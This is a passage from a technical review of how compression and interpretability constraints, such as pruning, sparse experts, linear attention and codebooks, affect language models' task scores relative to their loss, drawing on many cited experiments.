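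Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found the same order of failure in LLaMA and Meta's older OPT models. The table gives the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping the average accuracy loss across four models within 5%. It also gives the perplexity of two of those models at that share.

| Task | Weights removed | LLaMA-13B perplexity | OPT-30B perplexity |
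|---|---|---|---|
| (Unpruned model) | 0% | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 30% | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Web questions from memory | 40% | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Trivia questions with documents | 50% | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Search questions with documents | 60% | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Learning a linear rule from examples in the prompt | 60% | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Questions whose document contradicts known facts | 70% | 20.0 | 14.6 |

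Removing half the weights of OPT-30B raises its perplexity from 10.9 to 11.4, close to the 11.5 of the unpruned OPT-13B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. Pruning therefore cancels most of the benefit of training a model 2.3 times as large, which in compute terms is a loss penalty of about 2. Much of what Jaiswal and colleagues describe as a failure of perplexity may come from treating small rises in perplexity as negligible instead of converting them to compute.

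Smaller ordinary models also lose abilities in the same order as pruned ones. Going from OPT-30B to OPT-13B reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory, whereas going from OPT-30B to OPT-6.7B reduced it by less than 5% on questions answered with documents provided. Jin and colleagues suggest an explanation that matches the earlier counting argument about memorising, and they add that learning from a prompt may need only a small general mechanism. A compute penalty is measured against smaller ordinary models, so a pruned model that forgets facts first doesn't necessarily have a larger penalty on facts.

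The MMLU results even suggest a task penalty below the loss penalty. Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B by 46%, to the size of the 7B model. With the best pruning method, it scored 46.3%, against 46.7% for the unpruned 7B model. The 13B model had taken nearly twice the compute to train, so the task penalty is about 1.9. In Jin and colleagues' measurements, LLaMA-33B pruned by half had a perplexity of 7.0, worse than the 6.6 of the unpruned LLaMA-13B, which took less than a third of the compute to train, so the loss penalty is above 3.5. The comparison is rough because the model sizes and amounts of pruning differ, but it gives no sign that perplexity understated the harm to MMLU scores.

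Jaiswal and colleagues have stronger evidence from pruning in rigid patterns, where a fixed number of weights in each small group are set to zero because some chips then run faster. No model pruned this way was adequate on factual questions. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), which reviews these results, accuracy fell by more than 97% while perplexity remained reasonable. A smaller ordinary model with reasonable perplexity seems unlikely to do this badly, so here the penalty on factual questions is probably far larger than the loss penalty.

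### Conflicting results on what breaks first

Finding an answer in the prompt was one of the most robust abilities in the pruned models, but copying a name from earlier in the function was one of the most fragile in Friedman and colleagues' code models. This is probably because the two methods simplified different parts of the model. Friedman and colleagues compressed the queries and keys that attention uses to find earlier words, whereas pruning removed weights throughout the network. Jin and colleagues pruned only one kind of layer at a time in LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on trivia questions by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, but both kinds mattered about equally for learning from examples in the prompt. Constraining part of an interpretable model may likewise do the most harm to whatever that part normally does.

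Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruned models summarised news stories well, but that quality dropped faster on longer stories. The models followed instructions adequately only up to about 25% pruning. *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, by contrast, cites work in which pruning improved instruction following. The two papers may define instruction following differently, since the conversations in Jaiswal and colleagues' test also required knowledge. Jaiswal and colleagues' pruned models also used fewer distinct words and repeated themselves more, much like Hu and colleagues' sparsest models.

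Quantization does less damage. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless for reasoning models, one with 8-bit weights and activations and one with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Jaiswal and colleagues had found that 8-bit quantization lowered performance on factual questions by 8 to 10%, so factual recall may again be more fragile than reasoning, although the models and methods were different. When quantization went beyond the two recommended settings, performance fell more on harder problems and in models trained by reinforcement learning. Harder problems might suffer more only because they need more compute. The effect of reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for predictions based on pretraining loss, which is measured before that training begins.

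Some of the damage to reasoning comes from the text that developers use to guide pruning. Many methods choose and adjust weights so that each layer's output stays the same on a sample of text, which may contain only prompts. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) adds the model's own written reasoning to the sample. On unseen mathematics problems, this kept a pruned 7B model's internal states much closer to the original's while it reasoned. A better sample can therefore reduce the task penalty while leaving the same number of weights.

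### Adapting to the constraint

A model trained under a constraint can adapt to it during training, but the models in the experiments above were simplified only afterwards. The experiments therefore probably overstate the penalty for a model that is interpretable by design.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark kept the autoencoder fixed and trained small corrections to the language model's weights, usually on only 15 million tokens. This closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap caused by inserting a single autoencoder. With seven autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. Adjusting the autoencoder also helps. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), a small correction layer placed after the autoencoder achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the autoencoder itself, and doing both added little.

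Adaptation could also change the ratio between task and loss penalties, because training favors the changes that lower the average loss most. In Chen, Engels and Tegmark's experiment, predictions got worse on 37% of tokens even though the average improved. If those included the tokens that decide a calculation or a line of code, the loss penalty would shrink while the task penalty stayed large. In their tests on MMLU and HellaSwag, adaptation recovered 26 to 45% of the points lost to the autoencoder, roughly in line with its effect on loss. But neither test requires a model to write out a long solution.

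## Controlled comparisons of sparse experts and restricted attention

Researchers have also trained many models that use mixtures of experts or limit how tokens attend to earlier ones. They imposed these constraints from the start of training, to save computation rather than to make the models understandable. The models are large enough for mathematics and programming scores to be informative. In these experiments, researchers change one part of the architecture, keep the data the same, and measure both loss and several abilities. These comparisons are the strongest evidence that the penalty from a structural constraint can depend on the task.

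### Sparse experts and mathematics

Nakamura and colleagues trained a grid of mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. They varied the model width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts in each layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts that process each token (2 to 16). They tested the models on trivia questions, HellaSwag, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of variations on GSM8K's word problems. They measured both accuracy and task loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer.

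Adding experts, with everything else fixed, steadily lowered the loss on training and held-out text. Scores on trivia and HellaSwag also improved. Mathematics performance improved only up to a point, after which the task loss rose and GSM8K accuracy could fall, even though the pretraining loss was still falling. A developer who picked the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have chosen one with too many experts for mathematics.

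The ordinary transformers that Du and colleagues trained fell on one curve of score against loss. The sparse expert models did so only on trivia and HellaSwag. On mathematics, their curve depended on how sparse the model was.

One reason seems to be the amount of training data per weight. Mathematics scores peaked near 20 training tokens for each weight, counting all the experts. With 125 billion tokens, that peak falls at about 6.3 billion weights, or roughly 16 experts per layer at the largest width in this design, 64 at the middle width and 256 at the smallest. This would explain why more experts kept helping with mathematics when the compute budget per token was small, while denser models did better when it was large. The narrowest models never had enough weights to pass the peak. Extra experts give a model more room for facts, but each expert sees a smaller share of the training text.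 Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data would raise the best number of experts, even for reasoning.

The other reason is the amount of computation each token receives. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token through more experts were better at mathematics, and this also held at a fixed number of tokens per weight. This resembles the earlier theorem that extra experts can't replace width. The model needs the extra computation during training. Nakamura and colleagues let a finished model use more than its original two of 128 experts per token, but this brought no lasting gain.

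They also tested whether later stages of development would remove the effect. In one test, each model answered every problem 128 times and only the most common answer was scored. In another, they applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems. Both raised the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse. But with even more attempts per problem, the decline became milder for models with eight active experts and steeper for models with two. When the researchers removed GSM8K's training problems and their synthetic variants from the pretraining text, the pattern was the same before reinforcement learning but partly changed after it. The reinforcement learning lasted only 105 updates, so it is weak evidence about the long runs that developers now use.

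Changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced a gap between mathematics performance and loss very similar to the one sparsity produced. Researchers who train an interpretable model with the ordinary model's settings could therefore attribute the effects of poor tuning to the interpretability constraint.

Nakamura and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming, using 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion of web text. On HumanEval and MBPP, the best models again became denser as the compute per token grew. But the models read the same Python four times, which may have confounded the result. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that repeated data harms mixtures of experts more than dense models. Held-out loss got noticeably worse at four repetitions for mixtures of experts and at about eight for dense models. By 32 repetitions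 the dense models were ahead. Repetition also lowers the training loss, because the model memorises the text, and this could hide the damage.

Four repetitions are probably too few to explain the whole programming result, because Jha and colleagues' mixtures of experts still beat dense models after that many. Repetition also doesn't explain the mathematics result, where held-out loss kept improving. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, scores on other tasks roughly tracked held-out loss, so the two can still move together in a mixture of experts.

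### Experts that people can inspect

Monet and MoE-X use specialised experts to make a model easier to inspect, and some evidence suggests that sparsity helps. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that the smaller the share of experts a model uses at once, the more its features tend to have a single meaning. They suggest that this could make models more interpretable without reducing performance.

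Nakamura and colleagues' results support that hope for loss and factual knowledge, but not for mathematics once the model has more experts than its training data can support. Having more experts with fewer active makes them easier to interpret, but it is also the change that caused mathematics performance to stop tracking loss. The analogy with interpretable models is very close here because they share this constraint, although Monet's experts are much smaller and more numerous than those in this grid.

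A developer may be able to avoid the problem by training on more text or activating more experts per token. Training on more text takes more compute, which a compute penalty should include, and activating more experts gives a person more to inspect. By 2025 several of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were mixtures of experts, so sparse experts are compatible with good reasoning when the developer has enough data.

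### Linear models and retrieval

Linear models, such as the Mamba models mentioned earlier, replace attention with a fixed-size memory that each new token updates. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, compared ordinary transformers with three linear designs (gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2). The study consists of 64 training runs of models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens of the same web text. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each. Allen-Zhu gave the linear designs equal memory and equal numbers of parameters per layer, and trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates.

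Half of the configurations include Canon layers, a small addition that lets neighbouring tokens exchange information directly. With Canon layers, the four designs reach nearly the same perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the 8-billion-parameter models are a nearly ideal test of whether equal loss means equal ability. In the table, the 13-test average covers knowledge and common sense. The passage questions are about a text in the prompt, and the BabiLong questions are about facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The last row gives Gated DeltaNet's results as compute penalties, interpolated between transformers of different sizes, as for PRISM, and slightly extrapolated for values below 1.

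| 8B model with Canon layers | WikiText perplexity | 13-test average | MMLU | Passage questions | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.19 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| Gated linear attention | 9.22 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.20 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| Mamba2 | 9.32 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| Compute penalty, Gated DeltaNet | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | above 5.9 |

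Gated DeltaNet has no perplexity penalty, and it scores slightly higher on exam questions than a transformer with the same budget. But on BabiLong it scores below the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, which took about a sixth of the compute to train. BabiLong is noisy, but all three linear designs score below that transformer's 45.3.

Allen-Zhu also wrote a simpler test. The prompt gives five people's birth years in five plain sentences, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and ends with a question about one of the years. Without the unrelated text, every model got at least 99% right. With 500 tokens of it, transformers of every size scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models ranged from 72.5% for the worst small one to 98.2% for the best large one. The smallest transformer therefore beat every large linear model here too, which again puts the penalty above 5.9. With 2,000 tokens, the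 best large linear model scored 68.2%, and the transformers of that size scored more than 97%.

The earlier theorem on copying doesn't explain this failure, because it concerns strings that are too long for a model's memory. Each layer of the large linear models can store about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. The models could represent a solution, but training didn't find a reliable one. Allen-Zhu could not tell whether the models fail to store the fact or fail to read it back. An interpretability constraint could have the same effect, so showing that a constrained model can in principle compute whatever an ordinary one can doesn't establish that it will learn to do so.

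Whether a researcher would notice the problem depends heavily on the test. A popular retrieval test hides one artificial sentence about a "magic number" in a long text. Every model scored above 99% on it with 500 tokens of text, probably because such an odd sentence is easy to find.

A harder question had the opposite problem of being too difficult for most of the models. The prompt gives three people's years of birth, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for one of those other people's years. This takes two steps, and guessing scores 33.3%. The whole prompt has about 100 tokens, yet every model stayed within five points of guessing except the largest transformers, which reached about 50% and lost most of that advantage once 500 tokens of other text were added. Most scores on this question can't be used to rank the designs or estimate a compute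 penalty, because they lie on the flat part of the curve, where two architectures may both fail even if one would learn the task much more easily.

### Small tests that train one skill at a time

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), the answer to this problem is to train small models on artificial data that contains plenty of examples of the skill. There are five tasks:

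- Depo measures depth of reasoning. The model reads a list of links in which each item points to another, and must name the item that is, say, four steps on from a given one.
- Brevo measures breadth. The model reads a network of dependencies and must list everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order.
- Capo measures memory for facts. The model reads invented biographies, and the score is the number of bits it stores per weight.
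- Mano measures calculation with memorised facts, using arithmetic that wraps around at 23. For example, (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) is 29, so the answer is 6.
- Lano measures how well the model learns the nested structure of an artificial language.

The model has to answer the reasoning tasks without writing out intermediate steps, because writing them out would turn a four-step question into four one-step questions. The training data also includes easier versions of each problem. Web text contains few problems of intermediate difficulty, which may be why models trained on it learn even two-step questions late and unpredictably.

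With Canon layers in every design, linear models stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. A single average would hide this difference because both abilities help predict text. Allen-Zhu adds that Mamba models often reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, so comparing designs at that stage would favour Mamba.

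These tests used models with at most about 100 million parameters, and each run cost 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs. They still predicted the benefit of Canon layers, the near tie between gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, and the weakness in retrieval. They measure how readily a design learns a skill when trained on it directly, not what it would learn from web text. The same researcher designed the tests and the Canon layers, so results from other groups would be valuable.

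Depo and Mano are useful for studying interpretable models mainly because the tasks suit small models. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are far too weak for GSM8K, but models of that size can learn either task. Training sparse and dense models on these tasks and comparing pairs with equal loss would give a first measurement of the penalty on reasoning without waiting for larger models.

### Canon layers, where loss and scores agree

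A Canon layer adds to each token's internal state a weighted sum of the states at that token and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means each coordinate has its own weight. Attention can also move information from one token to the next, but using it for such a simple job is wasteful. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters. Allen-Zhu's recipe also reduces the part of attention that encodes position, so the results below are for both changes together.

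In the 8-billion-parameter transformer, this recipe lowered perplexity from 9.60 to 9.19. Judging by the difference between the ordinary models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer would need about 1.26 times as much compute to match that. It would also need about 1.26 times as much to match the improvement on MMLU, from 60.6% to 62.4%. The factor is 1.2 for the 13-test average and 1.5 for BabiLong, while scores on the passage questions barely changed. Allen-Zhu estimates from the training curves that the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with 28% fewer tokens, a factor of 1.4. So for a general improvement to how the model works, the change in loss predicted the change in exam scores quite well.

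Earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had shown no clear benefit, because differences of 2 to 4 points between random seeds obscured it. The PRISM pairs were trained on only 10 billion tokens. When an interpretable and an ordinary model trained at that scale get similar scores, the experiment may be too small to detect a difference.

### Small restrictions on attention

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) studied changes that are much milder than linear models and that existing transformers already use. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, then trained each for another 10 billion tokens to handle long inputs. The models differed in how they rescale internal values, whether attention heads share keys and values, whether three quarters of the layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and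 how long the training texts were.

On HELMET, a set of tasks with long inputs, the finished models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 with 32,000 tokens of input. Loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of the variation in those scores, and the average of 16 standard tests explained 17%. The number of restrictions applied to each model, out of four, explained 67%. Loss was a poor predictor partly because it hardly differed between the models, so a developer could see nearly the same loss in models whose HELMET scores differed by up to 26 points.

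More training on long inputs didn't close the gap. After 50 billion tokens of it, the worst design still performed worse than the design of Meta's Llama 3 did after 1 billion. Counting only this training, the penalty is more than a factor of 50.

The restrictions also amplified each other's penalties. Limiting most layers to recent tokens lowered scores by 1.1 points when every head had its own keys and values, but by 9 points on average when heads shared them. Several interpretability constraints that each have a small measured penalty could therefore have a large one together, so anyone combining them would have to test the combination.

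### Higher loss with better scores

The mismatch can also go the other way, though there is less evidence for this. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two ordinary transformers, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 250 billion tokens. One had 512 layers of width 1,024 and the other had 128 layers of width 2,048, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. Chen and Wei report that the wider model had the lower training loss, but the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 52.3 for the deeper one and 52.2 for the wider one. The deeper model scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K (38.1% against 35.3% on the latter), while the wider model scored higher on most common-sense tests.

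This comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of tuning, because the deep model had twice the wide model's learning rate. When Chen and Wei trained the deep model at the wide model's learning rate, it scored only 31.1% on GSM8K and 49.4 on average, clearly worse than the wide model. The deep model's original lead of 2.8 points on GSM8K is also only about one and a half times its standard error. Depth may still help with reasoning at a given loss, since it provides more sequential steps, which reasoning may need.

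Their main subject is Keel, a design for very deep models. In most transformers each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model normalises (rescales) only the copy of that total that the next layer reads. Keel normalises the total itself after every addition:

x_next = LN(αx + F(LN(x)))

Here x is the running total, F is the layer, LN is the normalisation, and α is set to the number of layers. Normalising the total this way usually makes the training signal fade before it reaches the first layers. The large α prevents this by keeping most of the old total at each step.

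At the lowest learning rate tested, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary design but a higher average score, 50.5 against 49.5. The gain came mostly from English and Chinese exam questions and common-sense tests. GSM8K scores were nearly equal (30.5% against 30.3%), and Keel did worse on the MBPP programming test. At the highest learning rate, Keel led by 3.2 points on average and by 5.7 on GSM8K. In separate runs on public text, with the learning rate tuned for each design, Keel had both a lower loss and a higher average score. Loss and average score therefore disagreed at a learning rate that a developer wouldn't choose for Keel.

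*Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a model that selects the order in which to apply its layers and can use a layer more than once. Its training loss was about 0.05 nats above that of a similar mixture of experts (2.80 against 2.75), which is a loss penalty of about 1.35 under the power law without a floor. According to the paper, higher loss commonly goes with strong task scores in models that do extra reasoning internally before producing a token. If so, a matched pair for measuring an interpretability penalty should also have the same depth, because a difference in depth might itself improve or worsen the constrained model's reasoning.

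### Which interpretability constraints work the same way

The experiments above limit how information moves between tokens, how much computation each token gets, and how much the model can store. Interpretability constraints affect these to different degrees.

| Constraint | Movement between tokens | Computation per token | Room for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many experts, few active | Unchanged | Small share of all weights | Larger |
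| Weight sparsity | Reduced where attention weights are removed | Reduced | Smaller |
| Concepts or prototypes at the output, with remainder | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| The same, without remainder | Unchanged, but details can be lost at the output | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Internal states built from a fixed list of codes | Reduced | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

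The retrieval failures of linear models are weak evidence about concept modules or PRISM. Attention retrieves information from the internal states of earlier tokens, while these designs rewrite only the final state, after the last attention layer. Without a remainder, the output could still lose a name that attention had found correctly, and this would look like a retrieval failure in the model's output.

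Weight-sparse models have few weights for the amount of text they train on, whereas mixtures of experts have many and do well on facts. OpenAI's weight-sparse models were trained on up to 35 billion tokens with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, or very roughly a thousand tokens per weight. Mathematics performance peaked at 20 tokens per weight in Nakamura and colleagues' grid, so OpenAI's models have far too few weights by that measure. If the comparison carries over at all, weight-sparse models should lack capacity for both facts and reasoning, and activating more of the network wouldn't help, since it is already all active.

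The results on small attention restrictions are more relevant to weight sparsity. Removing most of the weights that form queries and keys limits the information attention can use to select tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues found that such restrictions can have almost no visible effect until the input is long. OpenAI's models had a context of 256 tokens, so their loss could not have revealed such a problem.

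Codes limit how much information each token can pass on. A state made of 8 codes from a list of 10,000 can take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ values, or 91 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 of those bits, which leaves room for a modest amount of information about its context. This limit resembles a linear model's compressed memory, except that each earlier token keeps a separate state. A model could therefore still look up a year of birth, but might lose finer distinctions that a long calculation or program depends on.

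Sparse attention could preserve or impair a model's ability to use distant context, depending on how attention is restricted. If each token can attend to only a few earlier tokens, but these can be anywhere in the context, it can still retrieve a fact stated thousands of tokens ago. It can't do so directly if it is limited to recent tokens, even if the resulting attention pattern is easy for a person to read.

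## Comparisons across training recipes, before and after post-training

A training recipe is the set of choices developers make apart from the architecture, such as the learning rate, the mixture of text and the length of training. An interpretability constraint usually changes the recipe too, because it adds training objectives or needs its own settings. Developers therefore need to know whether loss still ranks models correctly when the recipe changes, and whether post-training preserves the ranking.

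### One recipe at many scales

The most favourable evidence for loss as a predictor comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games played online, writing each move as four tokens. They used one architecture in 10 sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, and 11 compute budgets spanning a factor of 1,000. They then fine-tuned some of the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

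With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on few games or a small model on many. The split that gave the lowest loss on held-out games was close to the one that gave the highest puzzle accuracy. For a given model size, checkpoints that were stronger after pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning. Within this recipe, post-training made pretraining loss a better predictor of puzzle accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest with the most reinforcement learning.

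Shen and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of compute. The slope g is the accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it depends more on T than on N.

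If the same formula held for a matched pair with the same size and number of training tokens, both models would have the same g. The gap in their accuracy would then stay at f(L) − f(L′) as long as both received the same amount of reinforcement learning. But the constrained model could catch up if it received more than the other model. If it were 3 points behind and each tenfold increase added 10 points, it would need about twice as much (10^0.3 times). Nobody has checked whether a constrained architecture has the same f and g. The fit also covers only puzzles of intermediate difficulty, on which accuracy had not yet levelled off.

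Reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy far more than accuracy over 16 attempts, which barely changed in the larger models and sometimes fell. On hard puzzles, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. So if an interpretability constraint had made correct solutions rare, reinforcement learning would probably repair only part of the damage. It also did not make up for the excess sparsity in the mixture-of-experts models described earlier.

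In a smaller experiment with mathematical text, Shen and colleagues post-trained 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning. But the checkpoints all come from one main training run, so those with lower loss had also seen more mathematics, and the experiment can't show whether the loss or the amount of mathematics mattered.

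### Settings that raise the loss and improve the final model

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied one setting of the training recipe, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. The amount of shrinkage is proportional to a number λ, which developers usually set to 0.1. The team pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on six sets of problems that require step-by-step reasoning.

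For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual λ gave the lowest loss of the three values tested, 2.609 nats. The loss was 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0. Under the power law without a floor, the loss penalties for these two higher values were 1.08 and 1.8. But after fine-tuning, both higher-λ models reasoned noticeably better than the model with the usual λ, so their task penalties on the reasoning problems were below 1.

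Within each group of models, lower loss still tended to go with better reasoning, though no group had more than ten models. For the largest model, λ = 1.0 gave both the lowest loss and the best reasoning. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models trained for a long time, a much lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

Weight decay is loosely related to weight sparsity, since it pushes weights towards zero without forcing them there. With more weight decay, a simple linear classifier could also recover the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal states. A concept module needs much the same property, so that kind of constraint could conceivably raise the loss and still leave a model that fine-tunes well. The analogy doesn't extend to OpenAI's sparsest models, in which nearly all the weights are zero. Even in Han and colleagues' experiments,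 extreme weight decay could badly damage the pretrained model.

The learning rate can produce the same reversal. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) instead kept it constant after a short warm-up. The table compares the constant-rate models with the best result from any of the usual schedules on each measure.

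| Model size | Pretraining loss (nats) | Test average before fine-tuning (points) | Test average after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

For a model with a loss of 2.5, an extra 0.127 nats is a loss penalty of about 2.3. The model's advantage after fine-tuning is small, especially at 1 billion parameters, but a penalty of that size should have made it clearly worse. It also performed better when Yano and colleagues added a mid-training stage and kept the learning rate constant during that stage too. They attribute the result to flatness, which Liu and colleagues had linked to useful features. Their tests after fine-tuning covered instruction following, exam questions and truthfulness, so the result may not hold for long reasoning.

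Researchers who compare an interpretable model with an ordinary one often tune each for the lowest loss. Judging by these two studies, the resulting differences in weight decay or learning rate could offset a loss penalty of about 2 once both models are fine-tuned.

### When the second stage uses different text

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a model whose relationship between loss and scores changed from one training stage to the next. The team, from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built an 8.9-billion-parameter model that predicts "concepts" as well as tokens. The model averages the internal states of every four tokens into one concept, predicts the next concept as a blend of entries from learned codebooks, and uses that prediction to help choose the next tokens. Nobody labelled the concepts, and the ordinary token pathway bypasses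 them, so the design does not make the model interpretable. The model is still a useful analogy for codebook models, which have been tested only at small sizes.

The team compared the new model with OLMo-3-7B, an open model of conventional design, using the same 5.73 trillion tokens. In the first stage of training, the new model matched OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens and finished with a loss 0.091 nats lower. It scored 2.5 points higher on average and 6.0 points higher on GSM8K. Its scores rose as its loss fell during the run.

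The second stage was a shorter run on a different mixture of text. At the end of it the new model's lead had shrunk to 0.027 nats in loss and 0.6 points in average score, and it had fallen behind on code. (The new model is larger and uses about 6% more computation per token, so this isn't a matched pair.)

The team also tried three recipes for the second stage, with equal budgets and different data. The recipe with the lowest final training loss produced the worst scores on most tests:

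| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training loss | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| HumanEval (%) | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 43.7 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Loss on worked solutions, code | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Loss on worked solutions, competition maths | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |

This reversal is not very surprising, because a model's training loss depends on the text it is trained on. A mixture with more predictable text gives a lower loss whatever the model can do. The team also suspects a mismatch between the training text and the benchmarks. The last two rows use the same text for every recipe, drawn from 177,202 solutions written by one strong model. Loss on that text ranked the recipes correctly for coding, mathematics, science and logic. This is weak evidence, though, because chance alone would rank three recipes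 correctly one time in six, and the four skills are not independent.

Loss on solutions was less reliable for comparing the two architectures. After the second stage, the new model had a higher loss than OLMo on the GSM8K reference solutions (0.381 bits per byte against 0.356) but solved more of the problems (83.0% against 79.7%). The same mismatch appeared on MBPP. On HumanEval, the new model had a lower loss on the reference programs but solved fewer problems (45.6% against 49.3%). HumanEval is small enough that noise could explain its result, but the GSM8K difference is about twice its standard error. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that the loss depends on a solution's wording as well as its steps, so a model can assign the phrasing a low probability and still do the calculation correctly.

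### Changes of scale and changes of recipe

In most of these results, loss ranks models well when a developer scales up one recipe, and less well when the recipe changes. Comparisons between finished models fit this pattern. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The average rank correlation with scores on six hard benchmarks was only 0.36, and for graduate-level science and competitive programming it was 0.25. They measured the loss after post-training, which can change how well a model predicts web text, so these correlations may understate how well pretraining loss would have predicted the scores.

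Patel and colleagues did much better with the text of expert solutions. They ran each model over the solutions once and recorded statistics at every token, such as the model's uncertainty and whether its top choices included the expert's token. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. When they allowed only one statistic, the one usually selected was how often the model's top choice matched the expert's token, giving rare tokens more weight. That fits the earlier argument that a few tokens decide whether a model succeeds.

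This method could be useful for interpretable models, because a model too weak to solve a problem can still be scored on how well it predicts someone else's solution. But the method's weights come from the scores of ordinary models. A constrained model might need different weights, just as the Intern-NCP Team's model did not follow the usual relationship between solution loss and accuracy.

Part of the contrast between scale and recipe is purely statistical. The chess models covered a thousandfold range of compute, which outweighs any small differences between them. The losses in the weight decay example differed by the equivalent of less than a factor of 2 in compute, so other influences could easily reverse the order. The size of the loss penalty therefore matters. If a concept module has a loss penalty of 1.2, that is weak evidence about which model of a pair will reason better after post-training.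 A penalty of 100, at the low end of the estimate for weight-sparse models, is far larger than any difference these settings reversed, although the penalty on a given task could still be several times larger or smaller.

Lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee better downstream performance even when the training recipe is fixed. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. Larger models generally had lower loss and were more useful for predicting chemical properties. Training one model for longer kept lowering its loss, but on 26 of 36 tasks, lower loss tended to go with worse predictions from its internal features. Molecules differ from ordinary text in many ways, and the model had only 4.9 million parameters, so this result is a reason for caution rather than an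 estimate of the effect in language models trained on text.

### Testing whether a constrained family stays on the curve

A developer could find out directly whether an interpretability constraint changes the relationship between loss and performance. The method comes from work on ordinary models. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of one architecture on six datasets and found that a simple curve connects a model's general loss L to its loss on the correct answers to a particular task:

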